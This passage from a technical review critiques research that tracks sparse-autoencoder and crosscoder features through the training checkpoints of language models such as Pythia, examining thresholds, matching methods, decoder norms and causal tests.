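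In *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, Horn and Elliott (2024) got a much less reassuring result after fine-tuning. They trained a one-layer model on English text and Python code. They fine-tuned one copy on the programming language Lua and another on short children's stories, then merged the two copies into a fourth model. They trained a separate SAE with 16,384 entries for each of the four models. They counted a feature as persisting if some feature in the next model had a correlation above 0.8 with it over 3 million tokens.

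Only 959 of the base model's features, about 6 per cent of its dictionary, persisted into either fine-tuned copy. In the merged model, 1,210 features could be traced to one of the fine-tuned copies, and 481 of those could be traced further back to the base model. The features that persisted were often generic, and about a fifth of those that came through the Lua model tracked punctuation.

Whether a feature counts as persisting or disappearing depends heavily on the correlation threshold, which Horn and Elliott set at 0.8 after inspecting examples by hand. Their main example of persistence, a feature for assigning a value to a variable, passed narrowly, with an average correlation of 0.85 across the four models. Their example of a disappearance is a feature for handling errors in Python, which fires on "except". Its closest relative in the Lua model had a correlation of 0.41. That feature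 still responded to "except", but was seven times as active on other tokens. The threshold classes this as a disappearance, but the Lua feature may be either the old feature grown broader or an unrelated one that shares a few tokens.

Horn and Elliott also did not measure a baseline by training a second SAE on the unchanged base model and counting how many features passed the same test. If only 20 per cent passed, most of the apparent loss would come from the SAEs, whereas if 90 per cent did, nearly all of it would come from fine-tuning.

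### Fifty features that last

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained an independent SAE on each of four layers at each checkpoint. They then used Hungarian matching to pair features from consecutive checkpoints by their firing patterns, and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. A chain of accepted pairs is a lineage, and a lineage present in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0 is a persistent carrier.

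The researchers found 51 persistent carriers in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. Of these, 37 and 29 respectively were already present at step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training. The researchers argue that this small group forms a scaffold around which the rest of the model's features develop. They claim that the group forms very early in training, that the model depends heavily on it, that early firing patterns predict which features will belong to it before their directions have settled, and that most of the model's active features have become connected to it by the end of training.

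Two details of the method affect all the results that follow. The study counts a feature as alive only if it fires on at least 0.5 per cent of a 20,000-token sample, which is 100 tokens. Few safety-relevant concepts come up in one of every 200 tokens of ordinary text, so the study is unlikely to have tracked most of them. The SAEs were also trained for only 4,000 steps of 64 tokens, or 256,000 tokens in all, though one appendix gives 128,000. The dictionaries for the smaller model had 49,152 entries, with 32 active on each token, so the average entry fired fewer than 200 times during training.

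That is very little training. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, the share of features that matched between two SAEs rose with more training, and was close to zero when the SAEs were trained on only 12,288 different activations. That test used a much stricter matching rule and compared directions, so its percentages don't apply here. But it shows that a match rate can depend as much on how long the SAEs were trained as on what happened in the model.

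### Were births really concentrated at the start?

According to Stecher and colleagues, the number of births per training step fell about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps and a further tenfold after that. The gaps between their checkpoints are 1,000, 9,000, 30,000, 40,000, 40,000 and 23,000 steps. Suppose the model never changed and imperfect matching produced 100 false births in every comparison. Dividing by the gaps would still give a rate that fell 40-fold, from 100 births per 1,000 steps in the first interval to 11 in the second and 2.5 in the two longest.

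The appendix contains a partial reply, in the form of raw counts. These count each new feature once for every token on which it fires. For Pythia-160M they are:

| Steps | Comparisons | Birth events | Events per comparison | Events per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 1,288,000 | 1,288,000 | 1,288 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 | 154,000 | 154,000 | 17 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 | 4 | 91,000 | 22,750 | 0.7 |

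The number of events per comparison also falls, first by a factor of about eight and then by almost seven. If every comparison had produced the same number of equally broad false births, that column would have stayed constant. So checkpoint spacing makes the fall look larger than it is, but doesn't explain all of it.

Some of what remains is almost inevitable, because the first comparison is with a random network and most of what training produces will count as a birth. It would be more informative to know when in the first 1,000 steps the births happened, but the study uses none of Pythia's ten saved checkpoints between step 0 and step 1,000. The counts also give extra weight to broad features. If early features fire on many tokens and later ones on few, the number of events will fall even if the number of new features doesn't.

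The most useful control is again missing, as Stecher and colleagues do not report how many features match when two SAEs are trained on one unchanged checkpoint. That comparison would show how many false births to expect. They did repeat the analysis with new random seeds (three for the smaller model and two for the larger) and with a larger SAE training budget. The number of carriers varied by no more than 12 per cent across the seeds, but two runs could each find about 50 carriers without finding the same ones.

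The counts are also hard to reconcile. Since a living feature fires on at least 100 tokens of the sample, 91,000 birth events after step 10,000 mean at most 910 new features. The smaller model ended with 2,408 active features, so about 1,500 of them must have been there since step 10,000, through five consecutive checkpoints. By the stated definition they are all persistent carriers, yet Stecher and colleagues count 51. Perhaps carriers had to meet further conditions, since one caption also mentions breadth and a steadily sharpening direction, or perhaps many unmatched features never entered the birth count. Either way, 51 is probably not the number of features that lasted.

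### Why broad features survive

The researchers sorted the features alive at step 1,000 by the entropy of their firing patterns, which is high when a feature fires on many different tokens. In Pythia-160M, 43 per cent of the features in the top quarter survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6 per cent in the bottom quarter. In Pythia-410M, the figures were 38 and 0.4 per cent.

These numbers are also hard to reconcile with the rest. The smaller model had 3,198 active features at step 1,000, and 43 per cent of a quarter of them is about 340, but the appendix lists only 37 lineages present at every checkpoint from step 1,000 onwards.

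Even if the survival gap between broad and narrow features is right, the method could have produced much of it. A feature that fires on 110 tokens at one checkpoint and 90 at the next falls below the threshold for being alive, while one that fires on 2,000 tokens can lose half of them and stay well above it. Broad features also fire more often while the SAE trains, so an SAE with a small budget is more likely to find them each time. Their correlations are also calculated from more tokens, so chance affects them less. A fair comparison would match broad and narrow features by how reliably two SAEs find them on the same checkpoint before comparing their survival.

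### How much the model depends on the carriers

To test whether carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them from all four layers at once and measured the rise in prediction loss. They compared the carriers with two other groups of about the same size, non-persistent roots and leaves. Roots are features whose firing tokens include those of at least ten other features, and non-persistent roots lasted fewer than four checkpoints. Leaves are features whose firing tokens include those of no other feature, and the researchers chose leaves that fire about as often as the carriers. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.9 nats means the probability the model gives the correct token falls, on a typical token, to about 40 per cent of what it was.

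| Features removed | Pythia-160M, rise in loss (95% interval) | Pythia-410M, rise in loss (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Non-persistent roots | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Matched leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and non-persistent roots overlap from 0.51 to 0.90. This overlap doesn't prove that the groups are equal. If both removals used the same 32 pieces of text, comparing the results piece by piece might have shown a difference, but the researchers report no such test. They also say that removing the carriers harms the model about 91 times as much as removing the leaves. That ratio has little meaning because the figure for leaves is slightly negative and its interval includes zero.

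In the larger model, removing carriers did clearly more harm than removing non-persistent roots in every repeat. But removing the leaves, which were supposed to provide a baseline near zero, also did more harm than removing the roots. One possible reason is that the leaves match the carriers in how often they fire, while the roots match them only in layer, number and position in the hierarchy. If features that fire more often matter more, the leaves are the fairer comparison in this respect. Removing carriers still did about twice as much harm as removing leaves.

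The carriers' content is also a problem for the scaffold account. A language model labelled the 51 carriers in Pythia-160M from the tokens on which they fire most strongly. It gave 32 a label with high or medium confidence, such as legal boilerplate, words expressing cause, or the openings of sentences. Removing those 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats (interval −0.31 to 0.17). The other 19 respond to things like broken characters, fragments of Chinese and Japanese text, and separators in web pages. Removing those 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats (0.06 to 2.55).

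Features that handle debris in the text therefore carry nearly all the measured load, and even that estimate is very uncertain. Stecher and colleagues maintain that the scaffold result would hold without these features, because the readable carriers are persistent too. On these figures, however, the readable carriers account for very little of the load.

### Meaning first, direction later

In the carriers, firing patterns at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with those at the end of training, but decoder directions started out almost unrelated to their final ones. Stecher and colleagues conclude that training first selects what a feature responds to and then adjusts its direction. This agrees with the drift Xu and colleagues saw.

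Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers chose the carriers. To qualify, a lineage needed a stable firing pattern from checkpoint to checkpoint, but not a stable direction. A group chosen for early directional stability might show the reverse. Rotation could again contribute, since it changes every direction but leaves firing patterns unchanged.

The researchers then replaced each carrier's final decoder direction with the one from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, slightly more than when they removed the carriers. They take this as evidence that the carriers get most of their importance from the later adjustment of their directions. But the old directions come from a different SAE, fitted to a model whose axes may have rotated since then. Putting them into the final dictionary adds a nearly unrelated vector wherever a carrier fires,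 which would raise the loss whatever the feature's history.

### Predicting carriers early

If early firing patterns could identify the features that will last, developers could watch a short list of them from near the start of training. Stecher and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict future carriers from six properties of each feature at step 1,000, most of them measures of how broadly it fires. Its AUC was 0.80 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger. The AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen future carrier above a randomly chosen other feature, so guessing would give 0.5.

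Carriers are so rare that the classifier is of limited use for finding them. Among the 3,198 active features in Pythia-160M at step 1,000, only 37 were future carriers. The 37 features with the highest scores included four of them, which is nine times better than chance, but the other 33 were false positives. Extending the list to 370 features would catch only about 17 of the 37 carriers. Since broad features are easier to match from one checkpoint to the next, the classifier may also partly be predicting which features the method can follow.

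### A mass extinction in one layer

Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of active features in layer 11 of Pythia-160M fell from 612 to 39, even though the model kept getting better at prediction. Stecher and colleagues found that the layer's activations had collapsed into a small number of directions. Their effective rank fell from 84 to 28, and then to 13 by the end of training. An SAE that must use 32 features on every token has trouble with activations like these. At the end of training, replacing the layer's output with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing it with a constant average. Training the SAE ten times as much resulted in 38 active features instead of 37.

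The researchers rightly conclude that something changed in the layer and that more SAE training would not bring the features back. But this doesn't show that the model lost more than 570 concepts, because an SAE that reconstructs activations less accurately than a constant would can't be used to determine what a layer represents.

The collapse also distorts a claim about the scaffold's growth. The share of active features connected to a carrier rose from 31 per cent at step 1,000 to 64 per cent at the end, which the researchers describe as recruitment. The largest late rise, from 45 to 62 per cent, came in the same interval as the collapse. It happened almost entirely because the total number of active features fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly in layer 11. The number of connected features rose only from 1,396 to 1,415.

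### One dictionary run backwards

Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, avoided matching by training a single SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B and applying it to 25 checkpoints, from step 0 onward. The SAE had 512 entries and allowed only one to fire on each input. The inputs were questions from MMLU and a harder version of it. A language model labelled the entries with subjects such as genetics or Newton's laws.

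Fewer than 3 per cent of the labelled concepts were active in the first 1,000 steps, and more than 99 per cent were active at the end. The share rose unevenly, falling by 32 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000 and then rising by 56 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues interpret the curve as the model gradually acquiring knowledge, and suggest that the dip may reflect a reorganisation of features.

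This design has the same weakness as Chopra's frozen SAE, but over a much longer stretch of training. If a concept's direction later moved, the concept would look absent at first. When only one entry can fire, unfamiliar activations may also all go to the same few entries, which would keep the share low whatever the model represents. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested a final-checkpoint SAE on the weights that Pythia-160M uses to turn its last activations into predictions. The SAE fitted the finished model but failed on early checkpoints. Some of the jump at step 40,000 may therefore have occurred because the model's directions had roughly reached their final positions.

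Sawmya and colleagues rotated activations into a common set of axes to compare models of different sizes, but they don't describe doing so for the checkpoints, which would take little compute. An active concept also doesn't mean that the model can answer questions about the subject, given that Pythia-12B scores around chance on MMLU.

### Comparing whole dictionaries

Some questions can be answered without matching individual features across checkpoints. In *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model trained on English and Japanese learns the languages separately or together. They used the LLM-jp models, which range from 150 million to 3.7 billion weights, and trained independent SAEs on successive checkpoints, using 100 million tokens for each SAE. They classified a feature as English if more than 90 per cent of the text on which it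 fired most strongly was English, as Japanese by the same rule, and otherwise as mixed.

In the middle layer of the largest model, most features during the first 400 million tokens of training fired on unrelated words in both English and Japanese. Between 400 million and 4 billion tokens, features became coherent and mostly fired on one language. One fired on "give", "gave" and "given", and another on Japanese names of countries. After that, features that fired on both languages became common again, but now the words shared a meaning, such as "assign" and its Japanese equivalent. The trend was stronger in larger models.

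Even if two SAEs find different samples of a model's features, this comparison can still get the proportion of bilingual features about right, provided that they are as easy to find as monolingual ones. But it can't show where the bilingual features came from. An English feature for "assign" may have broadened to include Japanese, or a new bilingual feature may have replaced it.

Inaba and colleagues added a causal test, which most of these studies lack. They took a checkpoint from step 10,000, when bilingual features were still scarce, and added to its middle layer a small amount of the finished model's activations on the same text. They kept only the part that came from 5,000 features of one kind. The outcome was perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is hesitating between, so lower is better:

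| Features added | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.70 | 25.78 |
| English | 18.53 | 25.64 |
| Japanese | 18.65 | 25.33 |
| Bilingual | 18.36 | 25.20 |

Bilingual features helped most in both languages, even more than English features did in English. The improvements were small, at around 2 per cent. Inaba and colleagues matched the groups by number of features but not by how often or how strongly they fire, so the bilingual group may have helped more only because it passed on more of the finished model's activations. But the early checkpoint could make some use of features it had not yet developed, which suggests that its later layers already process that part of the activation space in a compatible way.

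## One dictionary shared by many checkpoints

A crosscoder is a single sparse autoencoder for several checkpoints. Feature 512, for example, is the same entry at every checkpoint, so there are no separate dictionaries to link. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the design in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (October 2024). Their main aim was to follow features through the layers of one model, but they also compared one of the company's Claude models before and after fine-tuning. Within a year, other researchers had applied crosscoders to checkpoints.

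### How a crosscoder works

Suppose the same token goes through T checkpoints and produces the activation vectors h(1) to h(T). The crosscoder has an encoder matrix E(t) for each checkpoint, but it adds up their outputs before applying ReLU, so the token gets a single list of feature strengths:

z = ReLU(E(1)h(1) + E(2)h(2) + … + E(T)h(T) + b)

Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared list:

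ĥ(t) = D(t)z + c(t)

Column i of D(t), written dᵢ(t), is feature i's decoder vector at checkpoint t, and its length ‖dᵢ(t)‖ is the decoder norm. Training minimises

L = Σₜ ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢ(t)‖

where Σₜ adds up over checkpoints and Σᵢ over features.

Separate decoders let a feature's direction drift between checkpoints. In the earlier toy case, a rotation changes a token's activations from (2, 0) to (1, 1.73). A crosscoder can represent both with a single feature of strength 2, whose direction is (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0.5, 0.87) at the second. As Lindsey and colleagues explain, a crosscoder feature remains the same feature if it fires on the same data, even if its direction changes.

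A crosscoder's decoder directions can vary in length, unlike those in an ordinary SAE. Its penalty multiplies each feature's strength by the decoder norm, so shrinking the strength and lengthening the directions to compensate doesn't lower the penalty. The length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint can therefore indicate how much of the feature that checkpoint contains.

To see why, take a feature that fires with strength z on some token, and let s be the amount of it in the activations at checkpoint t. If its decoder vector points the right way and has length m, it contributes

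(s − zm)² + λzm

to the loss. When the feature is absent, s is 0 and both terms grow with m, so the best length is 0. When s is greater than λ/2, setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (s − λ/2) / z

When λ is 0.1 and z is 2, a feature present in amounts 0, 1 and 2 at three checkpoints gets decoder norms of 0, 0.475 and 0.975. An amount of 0.04 also gets a norm of 0, so a weak feature can look absent. This is one reason some features wrongly appear to belong to a single checkpoint.

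The penalty adds together a feature's norms at the different checkpoints, which pushes small norms toward zero. Lindsey and colleagues also considered using the square root of the sum of the squared norms, but this would put hardly any pressure on small norms. If a feature has norm 1 at one checkpoint, giving it a norm of 0.1 at another raises the simple sum by 0.1 but the square root by only 0.005. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) relies on the same pressure toward zero to follow features as a network learns one task after another.

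### Thirty-two checkpoints of Pythia

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens and 32 checkpoints for each model. Their largest crosscoder for Pythia-160M had 98,304 features. Because it had an encoder and a decoder for every checkpoint, it had about 4.8 billion weights, thirty times as many as Pythia-160M itself. It reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as an SAE trained on that checkpoint alone.

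Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features existed at step 0, and their norms dipped and recovered around step 128 and then gradually declined. Emergent features started to grow around step 1,000 and peaked at various times after that. Most features in the two lowest layers were initialisation features, which fits Xu and colleagues' finding that features for single tokens are present from the start.

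The growth began around step 1,000, but Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so it could have started anywhere from about 1 to 4 billion tokens into training. Ge and colleagues found the same approximate date when they repeated the analysis on two copies of Pythia-160M with other random seeds, on a GPT-2 model from Stanford, with different text, and with half as many checkpoints.

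Directions also changed most around step 1,000. The directions of emergent features before that point were nearly at right angles to their directions after it. They then turned slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000. The evidence for this slow drift is stronger than the evidence for the sharp turn. Emergent features hardly exist before step 1,000, so their early decoder vectors may be mostly noise, and in 768 dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to almost any other. A rotation of the whole layer could also contribute to the change. If the layer did turn this sharply, that would help explain why Sawmya and colleagues' final-checkpoint dictionary showed so few active concepts in the first 1,000 steps.

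More complex features tended to peak later, but complexity was a weak predictor of when a feature would peak. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The correlation between the rating and the time of the peak was 0.309, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.12 to 0.48. This is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002), but it accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in peak times.

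In Pythia-6.9B, a few well-studied types of feature arose in a clearer order. Features that respond to the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a pattern it has already seen in the passage, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order fits earlier work, which found that induction depends on information about previous tokens. But the induction features arose surprisingly late. *Learning to Read Out* cites work in which large models acquire induction 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training, or by about step 3,000 in a run of Pythia's length. The later features may refine an ability the model already had.

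### What the decoder norm measures

All these dates rely on the decoder norm as a measure of a feature's presence. Ge and colleagues checked this measure with probes. For each feature in a small crosscoder of 6,144 features, they labeled tokens by whether the feature fires on them, then trained a separate probe on each checkpoint's activations to predict those labels. If a checkpoint represents the feature well, the probe should make few errors.

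The correlation between probe error and decoder norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153. This is good evidence that norms rise and fall with the information present in the activations, because the probes never use the decoder. But correlation compares only the shapes of the two curves. A feature's norm could fall to near zero while its probe error only doubled from 1 to 2 per cent. The correlation could still be close to −1, even though the model had kept almost all of the information.

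A feature's decoder norm can also fall when the feature has not weakened. Ge and colleagues rescaled the activations to have the same average length at every checkpoint, so a decoder norm measures a feature's share of the activations. If a feature for the word "century" contributes a vector of length 3 at every checkpoint while other features raise the typical activation's length from 10 to 30, its share falls from 0.3 to 0.1. Ge and colleagues saw a similar effect in GPT-2, where signals for a token's position initially dominated the activations and made the initialisation features look weak. This effect may also partly explain why those features gradually decline in Pythia.

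### How long features last

Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the number of checkpoints at which its decoder norm is above 0.3. They report that most emergent features last for more than 60 per cent of checkpoints and conclude that models retain what they learn.

The percentage depends on the choice of checkpoints. Twenty of the 32 come from before step 10,000, and 11 of those from before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and survives to the end is therefore present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66 per cent. The table gives other cases.

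| Feature's history | Checkpoints | Share of checkpoints | Share of training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms at step 1,000, lasts to the end | 21 | 66% | 99% |
| Forms at step 3,000, lasts to the end | 19 | 59% | 98% |
| Forms at step 14,000, lasts to the end | 12 | 38% | 90% |
| Present at step 0, gone after step 9,000 | 20 | 63% | 6% |

An emergent feature must be present at 20 or more checkpoints to pass 60 per cent, so one that first appears at step 1,000 can be missing from only one later checkpoint. "Above 60 per cent" therefore means that most emergent features formed early and almost never dropped below the threshold, so the evidence that these features persist is stronger than it looks. But a feature that forms after step 2,000 can't reach 60 per cent even if it never disappears, so the figure doesn't measure how well late features last. Late features include many of the more complex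 ones, and may well include concepts such as deception. The share of checkpoints at which each feature survives after it first appears would be more informative.

The threshold of 0.3 is also somewhat arbitrary. Doubling all of a feature's strengths and halving all of its decoder norms leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, but a norm of 0.4 becomes 0.2, so the feature counts as dead. *Learning to Read Out*, which uses the same type of crosscoder, therefore interprets only the shape of a norm's path and divides each path by its maximum. Ge and colleagues also divide by the maximum in their plots, but their formula for lifetime uses the unscaled norm.

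A third complication is the rule for when a feature fires. In place of plain ReLU, Ge and colleagues let feature i fire at checkpoint t only if

zᵢ‖dᵢ(t)‖ > θᵢ

where θᵢ is a learned threshold that starts at 0.1. (Here zᵢ is the strength before the rule applies.) At that starting value, a feature with a norm of 0.25 is dead by the lifetime measure but still fires on every token where its strength is above 0.4. With a norm of 0.05, it fires only where its strength is above 2. A fading feature thus loses its weaker examples first. The rule also leaves absent features with a small positive norm, so the researchers need some cut-off to define death at all.

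The crosscoder can also make a feature appear to die when its concept has only moved to another dictionary entry. Ge and colleagues found three features that all fire on long passages of repeated text, each active during a different stretch of training. Every checkpoint after step 2,000 had almost exactly one feature for this concept, but larger dictionaries divided its history among more entries. The split features mostly fired often, and their firing patterns differed slightly. Because a crosscoder uses the same activation strengths for every checkpoint, it has limited ability to represent a gradual change in what a feature responds to, and may show such a change as one feature replacing another.

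### Which features affect grammar

To connect features with behaviour, Ge and colleagues used subject-verb agreement. Given "The teachers near the desk", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be the difference between the scores the model gives the two verbs. The researchers compared each sentence with a version whose subject has the other number, and estimated each feature's contribution as

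attribution = (strength in the original − strength in the altered version) × (change in m per unit of strength)

If a plural-noun feature has strength 3 on "teachers" and 0 on "teacher", and each unit of strength adds 0.5 to m, its attribution is 1.5. The amount added per unit depends on the checkpoint's decoder vector and on the layers above, so the attribution can change during training even though the checkpoints share the same strengths.

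In Pythia-160M, features for plural nouns contributed first. Later contributions came from features that mark the phrase between subject and verb, such as "near the desk", or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were each the largest contributor at different times. Removing a few tens of the top features disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only those features largely restored it. Random features had much less effect. On a harder task, working out who receives the drink in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", removing the top features hurt performance, but keeping only them was not enough to restore it.

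These tests show more than firing patterns can, but they detect a feature only when it affects the output. *Learning to Read Out* found that at step 512 of Pythia-6.9B, a probe could identify almost perfectly from the final activations whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The weights that turn activations into predictions did not yet use this information. A low attribution at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence that the concept is missing.

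### Relative indirect effects

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut compared only two or three checkpoints at a time and focused on when each feature matters for a task. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each. For Pythia, the main three checkpoints were at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (steps 512, 2,000 and 143,000). The first two lie on either side of Ge and colleagues' turning point. They chose these checkpoints because accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent at 4 billion.

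A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

when its strength is set to zero. A positive IE means that the feature was helping. The relative indirect effect, RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE(t) = |IE(t)| / (|IE(1B)| + |IE(4B)| + |IE(286B)|)

The formula discards the overall size of a feature's effects and their signs, so features with effects of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, of 6, 3 and 1, or of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1 all score [0.6, 0.3, 0.1].

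The researchers estimated IE from gradients, then checked the estimates by deleting the ten most important features one at a time. On Pythia, the ratio of a feature's real effects at two checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.945 with RelIE and 0.787 with the relative decoder norm, the equivalent share calculated from norms. A decoder norm is therefore a fair guide to a feature's causal importance but can mislead, particularly early in training. For one type of sentence, the correlation was only 0.316 when comparing the 128-million-token and 1-billion-token checkpoints.

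These are some of the features that mattered most in Pythia:

| RelIE at 1B, 4B and 286B | What the feature responds to |
|---|---|
| 0.53, 0.33, 0.15 | The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" |
| 0.52, 0.01, 0.46 | "man" (feature 3852) |
| 0.02, 0.68, 0.30 | Plural nouns for people, such as "students" |
| 0.00, 0.18, 0.82 | Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" |
| 0.00, 0.01, 0.99 | Prepositions |

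Early features mostly respond to particular words or word pieces, and later ones to grammatical classes. New features kept gaining influence after accuracy had levelled off. The researchers wrote the labels themselves, but without seeing the RelIE scores, so they are less likely to have found the trend because they expected it. The crosscoder represented the final checkpoint least well. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction raised the prediction loss by 0.03 nats at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion. The loss rose less at early checkpoints partly because the model already predicted poorly, but the list of late features is still probably the least complete.

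In the multilingual BLOOM model, early features were often specific to one language, while later ones increasingly worked across several, as Inaba and colleagues found with separate dictionaries. Much of the overlap between Hindi and the other languages came from punctuation features, so shared features are not always evidence of shared grammar.

### A feature that seems to come back

Feature 3852 had over half of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, almost none at 4 billion, and nearly half at 286 billion. If the scores are right, the feature lost its causal role and later regained it. This would matter for safety, because a developer who tested the 4-billion-token checkpoint might conclude that training had eliminated a feature that the finished model would use.

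The scores have several possible explanations. At 4 billion tokens, a more general feature for singular nouns might have masked "man", leaving it represented but unused on this task. Alternatively, the representation may have disappeared and formed again. A high decoder norm at 4 billion tokens would point to masking, but the published list of features gives only RelIE. The list also omits the sign of the effect, so the feature could have helped at 1 billion tokens and done harm at 286 billion.

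Even the size of the effect is unclear. The researchers say they set any IE below 0.1 to zero. If so, the score of 0.01 means the effect was at least 0.1 at 4 billion tokens and at least 3.4 at 1 billion. Deleting this one feature at 1 billion tokens would have changed the odds between the two verbs by a factor of 30. That seems implausibly large, so perhaps the researchers applied the threshold only when choosing which features to examine.

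Crosscoders trained on pairs of checkpoints give some independent support for the loss of the "man" feature, but not for its recovery. In the pair from 1 billion and 4 billion tokens, a feature for words beginning with "man" had a RelIE of 0.10, meaning that nine-tenths of its effect came at the earlier checkpoint. In the pair from 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, none of the labelled top features responds to "man". Two other features in the triplet, for "woman" and for line breaks, show a similar dip, so the change around 4 billion tokens may not be limited to one word. Repeating the analysis at several checkpoints on either side could test this.

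### Token statistics first, then features

Prediction loss falls fastest in the first 1,000 steps, before most emergent features exist. Ge and colleagues propose that during this time the model is mainly learning how common each token is and which token tends to follow which, and that it starts to build features only after it has learned nearly all it can from these statistics. They call the two periods the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

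As evidence, they measured the mismatch between the model's predictions and the true frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Both mismatches fell to low values early in training, while the loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that used only these frequencies.

They also estimated how much room the features take up. The dimensionality of feature i at one checkpoint is

‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

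where d̂ᵢ is dᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all others scores 1. In the toy case with three features spaced evenly in two dimensions, each scores 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds, and the total is 2. Around the turning point, the total in both Pythia models fell and then rose, eventually reaching about 70 per cent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features were compressed to make room for emergent ones.

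The order is plausible, but the crosscoder may exaggerate the boundary. It penalizes features more heavily if they fire often, and a network that has only learned token frequencies may rely on directions that are almost always active. The absence of emergent features before step 1,000 therefore shows only that the model had few sparse features by then.

A method that uses no dictionary places the appearance of some concepts earlier in training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 chosen concepts through 19 checkpoints of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. At each checkpoint, they trained a probe to find the directions that encode a concept, such as a word's part of speech, and measured how much of the loss gradient lay along those directions. This gradient shows how the prediction error would respond to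 small changes in the activations. For example, if 16 directions out of 2,048 capture 3.1 per cent of the squared gradient, that is four times what 16 random directions would capture. To allow for memorised words, they took the logarithm of the result and subtracted the logarithm of the result for a probe trained on arbitrary labels.

For most of the grammatical and semantic categories, this measure peaked between steps 64 and 1,000. Its first peak came before the steepest rise in probe performance for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 of the 12 in Pythia-1B. Training was therefore already acting on parts of speech and types of names during the supposed statistical phase. Several measures of token statistics also grew again late in training. The two kinds of learning appear to overlap, with a change in emphasis around step 1,000.

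### How the dates compare with those from separate dictionaries

| Study | Dictionary | Main early change | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each SAE starts from the previous one | Token-level features present at step 0 | Mostly gradual |
| Stecher and colleagues | Independent SAEs, matched afterwards | Births concentrated before step 1,000 | Rapid at first, then much slower |
| Ge and colleagues | Crosscoder on activations | Emergent features begin near step 1,000 | Some gradual, some abrupt |
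| *Learning to Read Out* | Crosscoder on output weights | Reorganisation between steps 512 and 1,600 | Varies with the model |

All the studies of activations report that a feature's direction keeps changing after its meaning has settled. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crosscoder largely fixes a feature's firing pattern in advance and lets only its direction and norm vary. It would find stable meanings and moving directions even if meanings changed. Stecher and colleagues' method of selecting carriers had a similar bias. The best support for the claim comes from Xu and colleagues' progress measure and Ge and colleagues' probes, which test whether each checkpoint's own activations contain the pattern.

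The studies differ on how suddenly features form, partly because they measure different things. Xu and colleagues' progress measure is an average, which smooths out sudden changes. Stecher and colleagues record births as yes-or-no events, which can't look gradual. The choice of axis also affects how sudden a change looks. A feature that grows from step 1,000 to step 8,000 takes up 5 per cent of Pythia's run on a linear axis, but about 18 per cent on a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

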